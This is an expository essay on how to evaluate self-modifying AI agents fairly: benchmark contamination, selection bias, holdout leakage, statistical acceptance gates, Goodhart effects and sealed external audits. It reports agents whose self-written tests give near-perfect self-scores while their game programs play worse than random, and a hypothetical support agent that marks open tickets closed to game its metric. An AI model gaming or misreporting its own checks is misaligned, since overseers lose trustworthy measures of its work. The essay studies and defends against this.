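In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, covers the audit in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and now rates the benchmark as flawed. Some leading models had seen some of the problems in training, a fault known as *contamination*. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 82 of them (59.4%). Because OpenAI chose problems that models struggled with, the share may differ among the other 362, but the 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

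Contamination raises a score without necessarily raising the difference between two scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same fixed model before and after self-modification. If the model had memorized the answers to 40 tasks and both agents could submit them, both would score 40 tasks too high and the gain would be unaffected. But if the original agent's crude editing tool spoiled 20 of those answers and the new tool spoiled none, 20 of the tasks gained would come from memorization, even though the tool really had improved. Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was probably in the training data of many models and Polyglot was less likely to be, which is another reason to give weight to the Polyglot results.

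Tests that reject correct work usually make a gain look smaller. If a fifth of the tests reject everything, an agent that improves from 50% to 75% will appear to go from 40% to 60%. Tests that accept only one of several correct solutions are worse, because they reward an agent for guessing what the test's author had in mind. The Darwin Gödel Machine was exposed to this risk because the model that proposed improvements saw the hidden tests, although the agents never saw them while solving a task. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that agents had memorised particular tests. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, the agents had no access to private tests or their results while they evolved.

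The tasks were also narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. Of the 200 that the strongest agents attempted, 153 came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and the rest from two other projects.

The 30-point gain still supports the conclusion that the final agent gets the same model to pass far more of these tests than the original agent did. Together with the Polyglot results, it is good evidence that the agent became more useful for coding, but it is not evidence that the agent can fix half of the bugs programmers encounter.

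### Is a better coder a better improver?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues also explicitly assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks should be better at modifying itself, because editing an agent's code is a coding task.

Some evidence supports this assumption. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every modification. Other results fit it less well. A version that always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench, though it should have done well if the best coder were also the best improver. Twice in the line leading to the final agent, a child scored lower than its parent and still had better descendants. These results might only mean that the search needs variety, but they show that an agent's own score was not a reliable guide to what its descendants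 would achieve.

Besides coding, self-modification requires working out why the agent fails and what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 did this throughout, and the agents couldn't alter the procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, adds that the assumption that an agent that improves at its task also improves at modifying itself is unlikely to hold outside coding. For example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at editing its own software.

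### Measuring the improver

A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The *task agent* does the work, and the *meta agent* rewrites the program, including itself. In the main experiments, the hyperagent could not change the tasks, the scoring, or the rule for choosing parents.

To measure a meta agent, Zhang and colleagues let it produce up to $k$ new task agents from a given starting agent, and see how much better the best one is:

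$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = S(A^{*}) - S(A)$$

Here $M$ is the meta agent, $A$ is the starting task agent, and $S$ is the score on test tasks, from 0 to 1. $A^{*}$ is the new agent with the highest score on a separate set of validation tasks. $M$ stays fixed, so the result depends on how well $M$ improves task agents, not on how well it improves itself.

The researchers first ran the system five times on two kinds of work, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. From each run they took one hyperagent. They chose it by how much its descendants had improved on it, counting distant descendants less, so they didn't have to assume that a good worker is a good improver. They then gave it something new, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, with 50 rounds to improve. By testing old and new parts in every combination, they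 could see which part mattered:

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Original | From earlier run | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| From earlier run | Original | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| From earlier run | From earlier run | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The third row matters most. Before any improvement, the hyperagents from earlier runs scored 0.0 on grading, the same as the original, but equal starting scores don't guarantee a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues describe two systems that both score zero, one of which gains 0.1 from any improver and the other 0.8. An improver tested on the second would seem far better only because of the system it started with. The first and third rows avoid this problem because both meta agents start from the same task agent and have the same number of rounds. Agents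 from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine customised for the earlier tasks had an imp@50 of 0.0 on grading, so ordinary progress on those tasks didn't produce a better improver.

The meta agents that transferred well had given themselves a record of past scores and a memory for lessons. One memory entry recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept almost everything, and included a proposed correction. Such habits could help with any kind of task.

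But the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The original task agent scored 0.0 on grading because it gave its answers in the wrong format. It scored 0.0 for the same reason on accepting or rejecting papers, a yes-or-no question that is hard to get wrong every time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. If the underlying model could already grade at 0.55, fixing the format alone would produce most of the 0.62. The wide interval in the second row suggests that at least one of the five runs with the original meta agent gained about 0.56, perhaps also by fixing the format. An evaluator could separate format fixes from better grading by starting every meta agent from a task agent that already uses the right format.

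One experiment started from a working grader that people had built. A meta agent from an earlier run, which could now also modify itself, raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain is smaller but perhaps more informative. However, the original meta agent wasn't tested on the same grader, so the result doesn't show which meta agent is better at making improvements.

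Five runs is also a small sample. The researchers report that the hyperagents' advantage in imp@50 is statistically significant by the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If they applied it to five pairs of results, they must have used a one-sided test or an approximation, because the exact two-sided test can't give a $p$ below 0.0625. The difference between the first and third rows is large enough that this hardly matters.

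Zhang and colleagues tested whether improvements build on each other. After 200 rounds in which the whole system could modify itself, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.640 on grading and the original reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Experience from earlier runs gave the system a head start, but there is little sign that it led to a better final result. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

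### What a rising score can hide

Even with sound tests and equal budgets, an average score can favour the wrong version if the mix of test tasks differs from the mix in real work. In the sorting example, which routine was better depended on how many lists were reversed. The evaluator should report results for each kind of task separately, so that people with a different mix of work can calculate their own average.

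The test score may also leave out how much the system costs to run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's better agents generally cost more to run than the original, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. A company that pays for each task may prefer an agent that solves 45% of tasks to one that solves 50% at three times the price.

The loss of a rarely needed ability is the easiest to miss. Suppose a modification destroys an ability that one task in 500 requires. A random sample of 200 tasks has a 67% chance of including no such task, and if it does include one, gains on other tasks will hide the failure. For an ability that users can't do without, such as restoring a backup, the evaluator needs a separate set of tests and should reject any candidate that fails them, however much its average has improved.

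## Testing fairly over many rounds of self-modification

A test on 200 random tasks can compare two versions fairly. It stops being fair when a system produces many versions, runs the same test on each and keeps the highest scorer, because picking the highest score also favors versions that got lucky.

### The best of eighty equal versions

Suppose a system produces 80 variants, about as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine tried in 80 rounds, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The evaluator scores each one on 200 tasks. A single score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent scores is on average about 2.43 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant should get about 58.6%, even though it is no better than the rest.

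That score would be impressive if only one variant had been tested, since a variant with a true success rate of 50% solves 117 or more of 200 tasks only about 1% of the time. With 80 such variants, there is a 55% chance that at least one does.

The evaluator should retest the winner on tasks that played no part in choosing it. Its luck doesn't carry over, so its expected score on fresh tasks is 50%. The evaluator should run the incumbent on the same fresh tasks and leave out the old scores, since averaging the old 58.6% with the new 50% would still give 54.3%. Only one variant should be retested, because if the evaluator retests ten of these variants and reports the best result, the expected score rises back to 55.4%.

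Selection is still worthwhile when the variants' true rates differ. Suppose those rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as large as the noise. The best of 80 will then score about 62% and have a true rate of about 56%, so half of its apparent lead over the average is real.

Wu and colleagues show both outcomes in an experiment with an image classifier. In each round, they trained three copies of the current classifier at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They picked the copy that did best on a set of development images and retested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. The first round's winner gained 11.7 percentage points in accuracy on the development images and 11.9 on the retest, so they adopted it. The second round's winner gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.016 on the retest, where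 only the new candidate was right on 401 draws and only its parent was right on 405, so they kept the parent. The candidate may not have been worse, but the retest gave no evidence that it was better.

### How a held-out set leaks

New tasks take a lot of work to create, so evaluators often use one held-out set many times. Even if the system never sees these tasks, information about them can leak through each score.

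Suppose the held-out set contains 200 yes-or-no questions. A program that knows nothing about the subject submits 101 lists of random answers and receives a score for each. It then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below half, so the lists now average about 52.8% correct. The program then answers each question by a majority vote of the lists. Because the small advantages add up, the vote is right on about 71% of the held-out questions, but it is right on only about half of new ones. A self-modifying system that keeps whatever raised its score can overfit in a similar way without any such plan.

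Two methods from 2015 reduce the leak by revealing less information. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions with a public leaderboard. It reports a new score, rounded, only if the score beats the best so far by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a best score of 50% and a step of 5 points, only about 7% of the random lists would get a new score. Once the best was 55%, only about one list in 500 would. Without new scores for the other lists, the program couldn't determine which ones to reverse, so the trick would fail. However, the Ladder also doesn't report real improvements smaller than the step.

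The reusable holdout, proposed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, suits a developer who also has training data. Whenever the developer asks how accurate a version is, the procedure measures its accuracy on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures are close, say 74% and 73%, it returns the training figure, which reveals little about the held-out tasks. If they are far apart, say 90% and 73%, the version has overfitted, and the procedure returns the held-out figure with some random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold for "far apart". The procedure can make only a limited number of these corrections before the developer needs new held-out data, but the developer can ask a great many questions as long as few of the answers need correcting.

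Many self-improving agents have no such protection. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the common rule "keep the change if the score went up" on small language models that edited their own prompts and were scored on the same 40 problems every round. When there was no real gain to find, the rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement, and the most fragile model ended up 4.9 points worse. A sample of 120 problems can miss a small gain, so some of those changes may have helped slightly.

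### A bet against the incumbent

ZayxShawn replaces that rule with a test that works like a series of bets. Like the sign test, it counts only the problems that exactly one of the two versions solves. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets half his money on the candidate on each of these problems. His money grows by a factor of 1.5 if the candidate solves the problem and halves if the incumbent does.

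If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the bettor's average wealth can't rise above 1 unit. He therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, since a higher chance would by itself push the average above 1. The gate accepts the candidate when the bettor reaches 20 units. The evaluator can check after every problem and stop at any time, whereas checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive.

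Eight gains in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. A candidate with 12 gains and 2 losses leaves the gambler with 32 units, while one with 20 gains and 10 losses leaves him with 3.2, though both solve ten more tasks than the incumbent.

In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, each agent started with a harmful instruction that an edit could remove. In five runs with each of two models, the betting gate accepted that repair and nothing else. The usual rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement. With the smaller model, both rules still led to the same final accuracy. With the larger one, the usual rule did worse on average, but its results varied so much that the difference could be chance. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as the betting gate in this experiment. When the repair could add only about 18 points, the betting gate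 gained 14, while the usual rule gained all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

The 1 in 20 limit applies to each candidate separately. If the system proposes 80 worthless changes, the gate may accept four of them on average. The limit also depends on the problems being a fair test of the candidate, which they may not be if earlier scores on the same 40 problems shaped the candidate. ZayxShawn doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole run.

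### A budget for errors

Wu and colleagues do offer a guarantee for the whole run. They fix a total risk $\delta$, such as 5%, of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, and give the $k$th candidate to reach the final test the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the shares total at most $\delta$ however long the run lasts. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is also at most $\delta$. This correction doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance, though ZayxShawn objects that such corrections do.

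Later candidates face a stricter test. With the same bets as before, the gambler now has to reach $1/\alpha_k$:

| Candidate | Share of the 5% budget | Money needed | Gains in a row needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 80 | 0.00077% | 129,600 | 30 |

The evidence needed rises slowly as more candidates are tested, but small improvements become hard to detect. Wu and colleagues consider a candidate that wins 55% of the comparisons in which the versions differ, with a limit of 512 comparisons. Their test would accept it 29% of the time at a 5% risk, but less than 5% of the time if it were the tenth candidate. Even the best possible test would accept the tenth candidate less than 15% of the time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how often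 a gate accepts real improvements of a given size, along with its error rate.

Whether the error budget is worth the extra evaluations depends on the system. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusts how finely it divides a curve to estimate the area under it. With a gate that relied on a quick check of eight samples, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one non-improvement. With the error budget, no run did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each candidate at a 5% risk, with no budget for the whole run, also produced no errors and took fewer evaluations than the error budget.

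In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. The systems still ended up worse than with the 5% test because the budget also rejected useful changes. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. A strict budget makes more sense when one bad change could do serious damage.

The guarantee also requires the evaluator to set aside each candidate's share of the budget before seeing any results, count failed attempts, and never reset the count after a restart. Each candidate needs fresh evidence, and the system must not be able to alter the gate or its records. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar budget and also tries to correct for the fact that adopting an edit can change the tasks the system later faces. It doesn't prove that the combined method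 is safe when the system proposes its own edits, and it acknowledges that the gate may never accept anything.

### When the score is accurate but wrong

An error budget limits mistakes about which version scores higher. It doesn't help if the score has stopped tracking what people care about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

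Suppose a company wants its support agent to solve more problems, so it selects versions by the share of customer tickets that close within a day. The share rises from 60% to 66%. If it falls back to 60% on new tickets, the rise was noise. If it stays at 66% but the agent solves no more problems than before, the share has stopped tracking how many problems the agent solves. The company may have selected versions whose curt replies discourage customers from writing back, even though none of those versions was trying to close tickets. If the agent has instead learned to mark open tickets as closed, it is gaming the measure.

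Moser and colleagues cite a finer classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart's law into four variants. In the *regressional* variant, the score reflects the goal plus something else, most simply luck, so selecting for a high score selects for both. In the *extremal* variant, the score tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extremes. For example, shorter replies may help customers only up to a point. In the *causal* variant, changing the score directly does nothing for the goal. For example, customers close tickets after their problems are solved, so getting them to close more tickets wouldn't solve more problems. The *adversarial* variant covers deliberate gaming.

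These problems need different remedies. Testing on more tasks reduces noise, but if the proxy is bad, it only measures that proxy more precisely. When a proxy no longer tracks its target, the company has to check the target directly, for example by calling a sample of customers. To stop gaming, the company has to take the ticket status out of the agent's control. Gaming is often impossible to distinguish from the other Goodhart effects by scores alone, so someone should also review what the agent did.

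### Three accepted improvements that halve the score

Moser and colleagues construct a case without noise or gaming where every accepted change makes the system worse. A program has six tasks, and the gate counts a task as solved only if the program finishes it within a time limit, while the true score counts correct answers however long they take.

The original program gets all six tasks right but always runs just over the limit. Each new version speeds up one task enough to meet the limit and gets another one wrong:

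| Version | Right and in time | Right but late | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate is sound and complete for the time-limited score, and it correctly accepts all three changes by that criterion. It cannot detect the losses because a late answer and a wrong answer both score zero. The same construction works with any even number of tasks, and the true score always falls by half.

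A longer time limit would reveal the problem, since the four versions would score 6, 5, 4 and 3. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a larger budget. The larger test should include both an old version and the current one, so that the evaluator can see the loss and revert if necessary. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these checks. Varying the dates would presumably make such adaptation harder.

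If users need answers within the limit, the time-limited score is the right one, and version 3 is the best of the four. The larger test is for cases where the evaluator chose the limit only to save time.

### Agents that wrote their own tests

In the previous examples, someone other than the system chose the test. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrote both a program and its tests. Each agent used a language model to write a program that plays an Atari video game. It started with a weak program and some initial tests, and could edit both in each of ten rounds. The tests gave the program a self-score from 0 to 1.

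The researchers also measured real performance on games that the agents never saw. They ran the final program for six complete games on each of five random seeds. These hidden games had slightly different rules from the practice games. For example, the game might sometimes repeat the player's previous move.

Seven models played five games each. The final self-score was at least 0.70 in all 35 cases, so it did not reveal that 15 of the final programs scored below random play. On Seaquest, GPT-5.5's program had a perfect self-score but scored 0 points, while random play averages 68. Six of the seven models ended with the lowest possible result on Pong, −21, despite self-scores between 0.83 and 1.00. The altered rules may explain part of the gap between self-scores and game results, since a program could play well under the original rules.

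Guo and colleagues report that some agents never found a good way to play, while others found one and then overwrote it. A program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points on Breakout, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, yet it passed nearly all its own tests throughout.

### What a sealed audit adds

The researchers' remedy is a *Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop*, or SEAL. Before the system adopts a new program, it runs the old and new ones on a fixed set of hidden games, separate from both the agent's tests and the final evaluation. If the old program averages $b$ and the new one $c$, SEAL accepts the new one when

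$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

The subtracted term allows for noise. It is a fixed minimum or a percentage of the old score, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 0.5 and a percentage of 5%, an old score of 20 means subtracting 1, so SEAL accepts any score of 19 or more. After a rejection, the agent goes back to its previous program and tests.

The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted each change, which limits the leak of information much as the Ladder does. By the tenth round, it has received nine yes-or-no answers. Apart from the effects of its own random choices, these can lead to at most 512 (2⁹) different final programs. A precise score after every round could give it far more information.

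Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that relies only on evidence visible to the agent. Let $r$ be the chance that the gate rejects a candidate that hasn't got worse, and $a$ the chance that it accepts one that has. Then

$$r + a \ge 1 - TV$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that any visible event has between the two situations. The reason is simple. The gate accepts with probability $1-r$ in one situation and $a$ in the other, and acceptance is itself an event that depends only on visible evidence, so the difference can't exceed $TV$.

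Suppose the only evidence is whether a program passes all its own tests, which good programs do 95% of the time and bad ones 90%. Then $TV$ is 0.05. A gate that accepts every program that passes will reject 5% of the good candidates and accept 90% of the bad ones, and no other rule can bring the sum of the two error rates below 95%. If the agent's tests were informative, $TV$ would be large and the limit would hardly matter. The theorem doesn't determine how informative an agent's tests are, and an outside audit helps only if it separates good changes from bad ones better than the agent's tests do.

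To see which parts of SEAL matter, the researchers compared six arrangements on Breakout. Two restricted how agents could use their own tests. One allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and the other required the program to beat a trivial player. A third kept the old program and tests unless the new program passed a gate based on the agent's own tests. The last column shows SEAL's audit with the numerical scores revealed to the agent. Each figure is an average real score over three runs:

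| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Must beat trivial player | Self-test gate | SEAL | Audit scores revealed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
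| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL did better than no protection with all six models, a result that chance alone would produce only about 3% of the time (two-sided sign test). The two restrictions on tests made four of the six models worse. A stricter test can still measure the wrong thing, since beating a trivial player doesn't show that the new program is as good as the old one. Revealing the audit scores lowered the result in five cases and left it unchanged in the sixth. The individual figures are uncertain, though. Doubao's three runs under SEAL, for example, spanned 52 points.

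The arrangements in this experiment didn't all produce the same number of candidates, so some of SEAL's advantage could have come from extra attempts. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on Breakout with equal numbers of proposals for four models:

| | No protection | Self-test gate | SEAL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Average fall from the best score reached | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

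The programs reached similar peaks in all three arrangements, so extra attempts don't explain the gain. The gates helped because they stopped agents from overwriting good programs. The self-test gate achieved 6.2 points of SEAL's 7.7-point advantage, and with DeepSeek it slightly beat SEAL. Most of the benefit in this comparison therefore came from keeping the old version unless the new one passed a gate, even one based on the agent's own tests. This casts some doubt on the paper's conclusion that an external check is necessary. However, the self-test gate did much worse in the first experiment, where GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 with it instead of 19.9, so its value remains uncertain.

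SEAL's advantage extended beyond Breakout. In 12 comparisons on three other games, it improved the final score in nine, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. On Pong, it raised GPT-5.5's score from −21 to −6.

The audit also made a clear mistake in a longer run with DeepSeek, when it accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered real performance from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. This prevented further damage but left the agent with a program more than a fifth worse than one it had before. The audit used a finite sample of games, which ranked the two programs in the wrong order. If the developers had saved the earlier program, a larger test of both could have corrected the error.

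The slack in SEAL's rule can also let small losses accumulate over many rounds. With 5% slack, a system could lose almost 5% in each round and still pass, leaving it with about 60% of its original score after ten rounds (0.95¹⁰). Jean Feng and colleagues called this gradual decline *bio-creep* in earlier work on updates to medical prediction models, which Wu and colleagues cite. One safeguard is to compare each candidate with the best earlier version as well as with the incumbent.

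### Gains that make later learning harder

A change can improve the score, pass every retest and still leave the system less able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the *utility-learning tension*. The system adopts any change that raises its utility on the evidence it has now, but that change may remove something it needs in order to learn from future evidence.

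To learn, a system must be limited in how many patterns it can fit. Suppose a system has ten points on a line, each labelled "yes" or "no", and labels new points by fitting a polynomial and answering "yes" where it is positive. There are 1,024 ways to label ten points. A quadratic can cross zero at most twice, so quadratics can reproduce only 92 of them. If the labels were coin flips, some quadratic would fit all ten only 9% of the time, so a perfect fit is decent evidence of a real pattern. Polynomials of degree 9 can reproduce all 1,024 labellings, so a perfect fit with one of them is no evidence of a real pattern.

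Raising a polynomial's degree by one never makes its best fit to the existing points worse, and often improves it. A system that optimizes only that fit may therefore keep raising the degree until a good fit no longer indicates how well the polynomial will predict new points.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. It is 3 for the quadratics and 10 for polynomials of degree 9. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the family of all rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Under this guarantee, a system with enough examples will probably do almost as well as the best rule in the family, wherever the examples come from.

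Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough. A version that contains a single fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, but if the system can replace that rule with any other over many rounds, it can eventually fit anything. Its record of successful changes may then be just overfitting, as with the polynomial of degree 9.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. Before looking at the validation data, the evaluator fixes a family of rules with limited capacity, and every version must stay within it. The candidate's measured error must also be lower than the incumbent's by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the family, and $\tau$ is the smallest real gain worth having. The margin includes $\varepsilon$ twice because both measurements may be off. If $\varepsilon$ is 3 points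 and $\tau$ is 2, the candidate's measured error must be at least 8 points lower.

With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least $\tau$. If the system starts at 30% error and the best rule in the family has 10%, it can accept at most ten changes worth 2 points each. The evaluator can also reuse the same validation set throughout, because $\varepsilon$ covers every rule the system could reach. The cost is that $\varepsilon$ is large. It is roughly proportional to

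$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on the VC dimension, $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. With $K = 10$ and $\delta$ at 5%, this is about 25 points for 200 examples and 3.6 points for 10,000, before multiplying by a constant.

This is a worst-case theory, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well despite their enormous capacity. Their proof that a system will destroy its own ability to learn also assumes that its utility directly rewards extra capacity. So they show that useful-looking changes can undermine learning, but not that this usually happens.

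Growth is one danger, but Wang and colleagues also prove that moving a system to a fixed, finite memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable. A system that optimizes for efficiency might adopt this change to save resources, and its scores on present tasks might not fall. To detect the loss, an evaluator could teach the old and new versions something new from the same examples and compare how much each learns.

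## Checking the new version against observation

In nearly all the tests described so far, a person decided in advance what the right result was. Someone wrote the expected outputs for the sorting program, the hidden tests for the coding agents and the specification for the proof. A version can satisfy all of these and still work badly if the person who wrote them left something out. Observation supplies outcomes that nobody wrote. If a system forecasts rain for Tuesday, neither the system nor the evaluator can change whether it rains. Someone still has to define the question, for example by stating how many millimetres in which gauge count as rain.

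### Scoring a forecast

To compare two versions by their predictions, the evaluator gives both the same questions, records their answers before the events and waits. One outcome reveals little about a forecast of 70%, since 30% of such forecasts should fail. The usual measure over many forecasts is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

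Here $f_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says 30% every day and scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Another says 80% on 30 of the days, of which 24 turn out rainy, and about 8.6% on the other 70, of which 6 turn out rainy. That forecaster scores

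$$\frac{24(0.2)^2 + 6(0.8)^2 + 6(0.914)^2 + 64(0.086)^2}{100} \approx 0.10$$

Both forecasters are *calibrated*, meaning that when they give a probability of rain, it rains on about that share of those days. An evaluator who checked only calibration would rate them equal, although the one who always says 30% doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score separates them because it also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. If the days are independent, the gap of 0.107 between their scores is about four times its standard error, so 100 days are enough to show who is better.

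The squares in the formula matter if the system being judged will adapt to its score. When the true chance of rain is $p$, a forecast of $f$ has an expected score of

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

which is lowest when $f = p$, so a forecaster does best by giving its honest probability. Without the squares, it wouldn't. With a 30% chance of rain, an honest forecast would have an average error of 0.42, and a forecast of 0% would have an average error of only 0.30. A system that kept whatever lowered that error would learn to announce that it never rains.

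The Brier score also reveals a fault that a coherence check misses. The betting agent described earlier made itself coherent by raising its probability for a claim from 0.51 to 0.99, though such claims are true half the time. This change worsened its expected Brier score on the claim from 0.25 to 0.49.

Scores can be compared only when they come from the same questions. In a desert where it rains one day in 100, a forecaster who always gives a 1% chance of rain scores about 0.01, even though they can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

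### Mercury's orbit

In physics, observation helped to decide between an incumbent theory of gravity and a candidate to replace it. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round the Sun by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Under Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these and leaves 43 unexplained.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier discovered the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859. Earlier, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, he had worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that place. He now proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested changing Newton's law instead. If gravity weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 rather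 than 2, Mercury's orbit would shift by the right amount. But the Moon's orbit would shift too, and better calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled that out.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing shift from his general theory of relativity. For each orbit, the theory gives

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{a(1-e^2)c^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass, $a$ and $e$ are the average size and the elongation of the orbit, and $c$ is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which makes 43. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein had no number to adjust.

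Einstein also predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the 0.87 calculated from Newton's law. Nobody had yet measured this bending. British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919 and reported a result close to Einstein's prediction.

Most observations could not help decide between the two theories, because both predict almost the same tides, cannonball paths and orbit for Jupiter. The new theory still had to match those observations, since it would have been a poor replacement if it had explained Mercury's orbit but got the tides wrong.

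### Does a known fact count for less?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists should judge a series of revisions rather than a single theory. Scientists protect a few central ideas, such as Newton's laws, and revise the assumptions around them when something goes wrong. Lakatos called a series *progressive* if it predicts new facts and some of the predictions are correct, and *degenerating* if it only absorbs facts that are already known. By this standard, adding Neptune was a success for Newton's theory. Adding Vulcan also made a new prediction, but the planet did not exist.

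Suppose a coding agent crashes on a file whose name contains an apostrophe. If it adds an exception for that one file, it has fixed only the known failure. If it instead changes how it handles all file names, names with spaces or dollar signs should work too, and an evaluator can test this with names that nobody had reported as causing a crash.

Mercury is a difficult case for Lakatos because astronomers had known about the 43 arcseconds for decades. If only facts discovered after a theory count as new, Einstein's most precise early success hardly counts. In 1973, Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a fact counts as new if the scientist didn't use it to build the theory. Mercury doesn't clearly meet this test either, because an earlier version of Einstein's theory gave a shift of only 18 arcseconds, and he listed this among his reasons for abandoning it.

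John Stuart Mill had taken the opposite view in the nineteenth century, that a fact supports a theory equally well no matter when it was discovered. Working physicists seem to have been closer to Mill. The historian Stephen Brush found that they generally gave the bending of light no more weight than Mercury's orbit. Some thought Mercury's orbit was stronger evidence, because supporters of rival theories had had decades to explain it and had failed.

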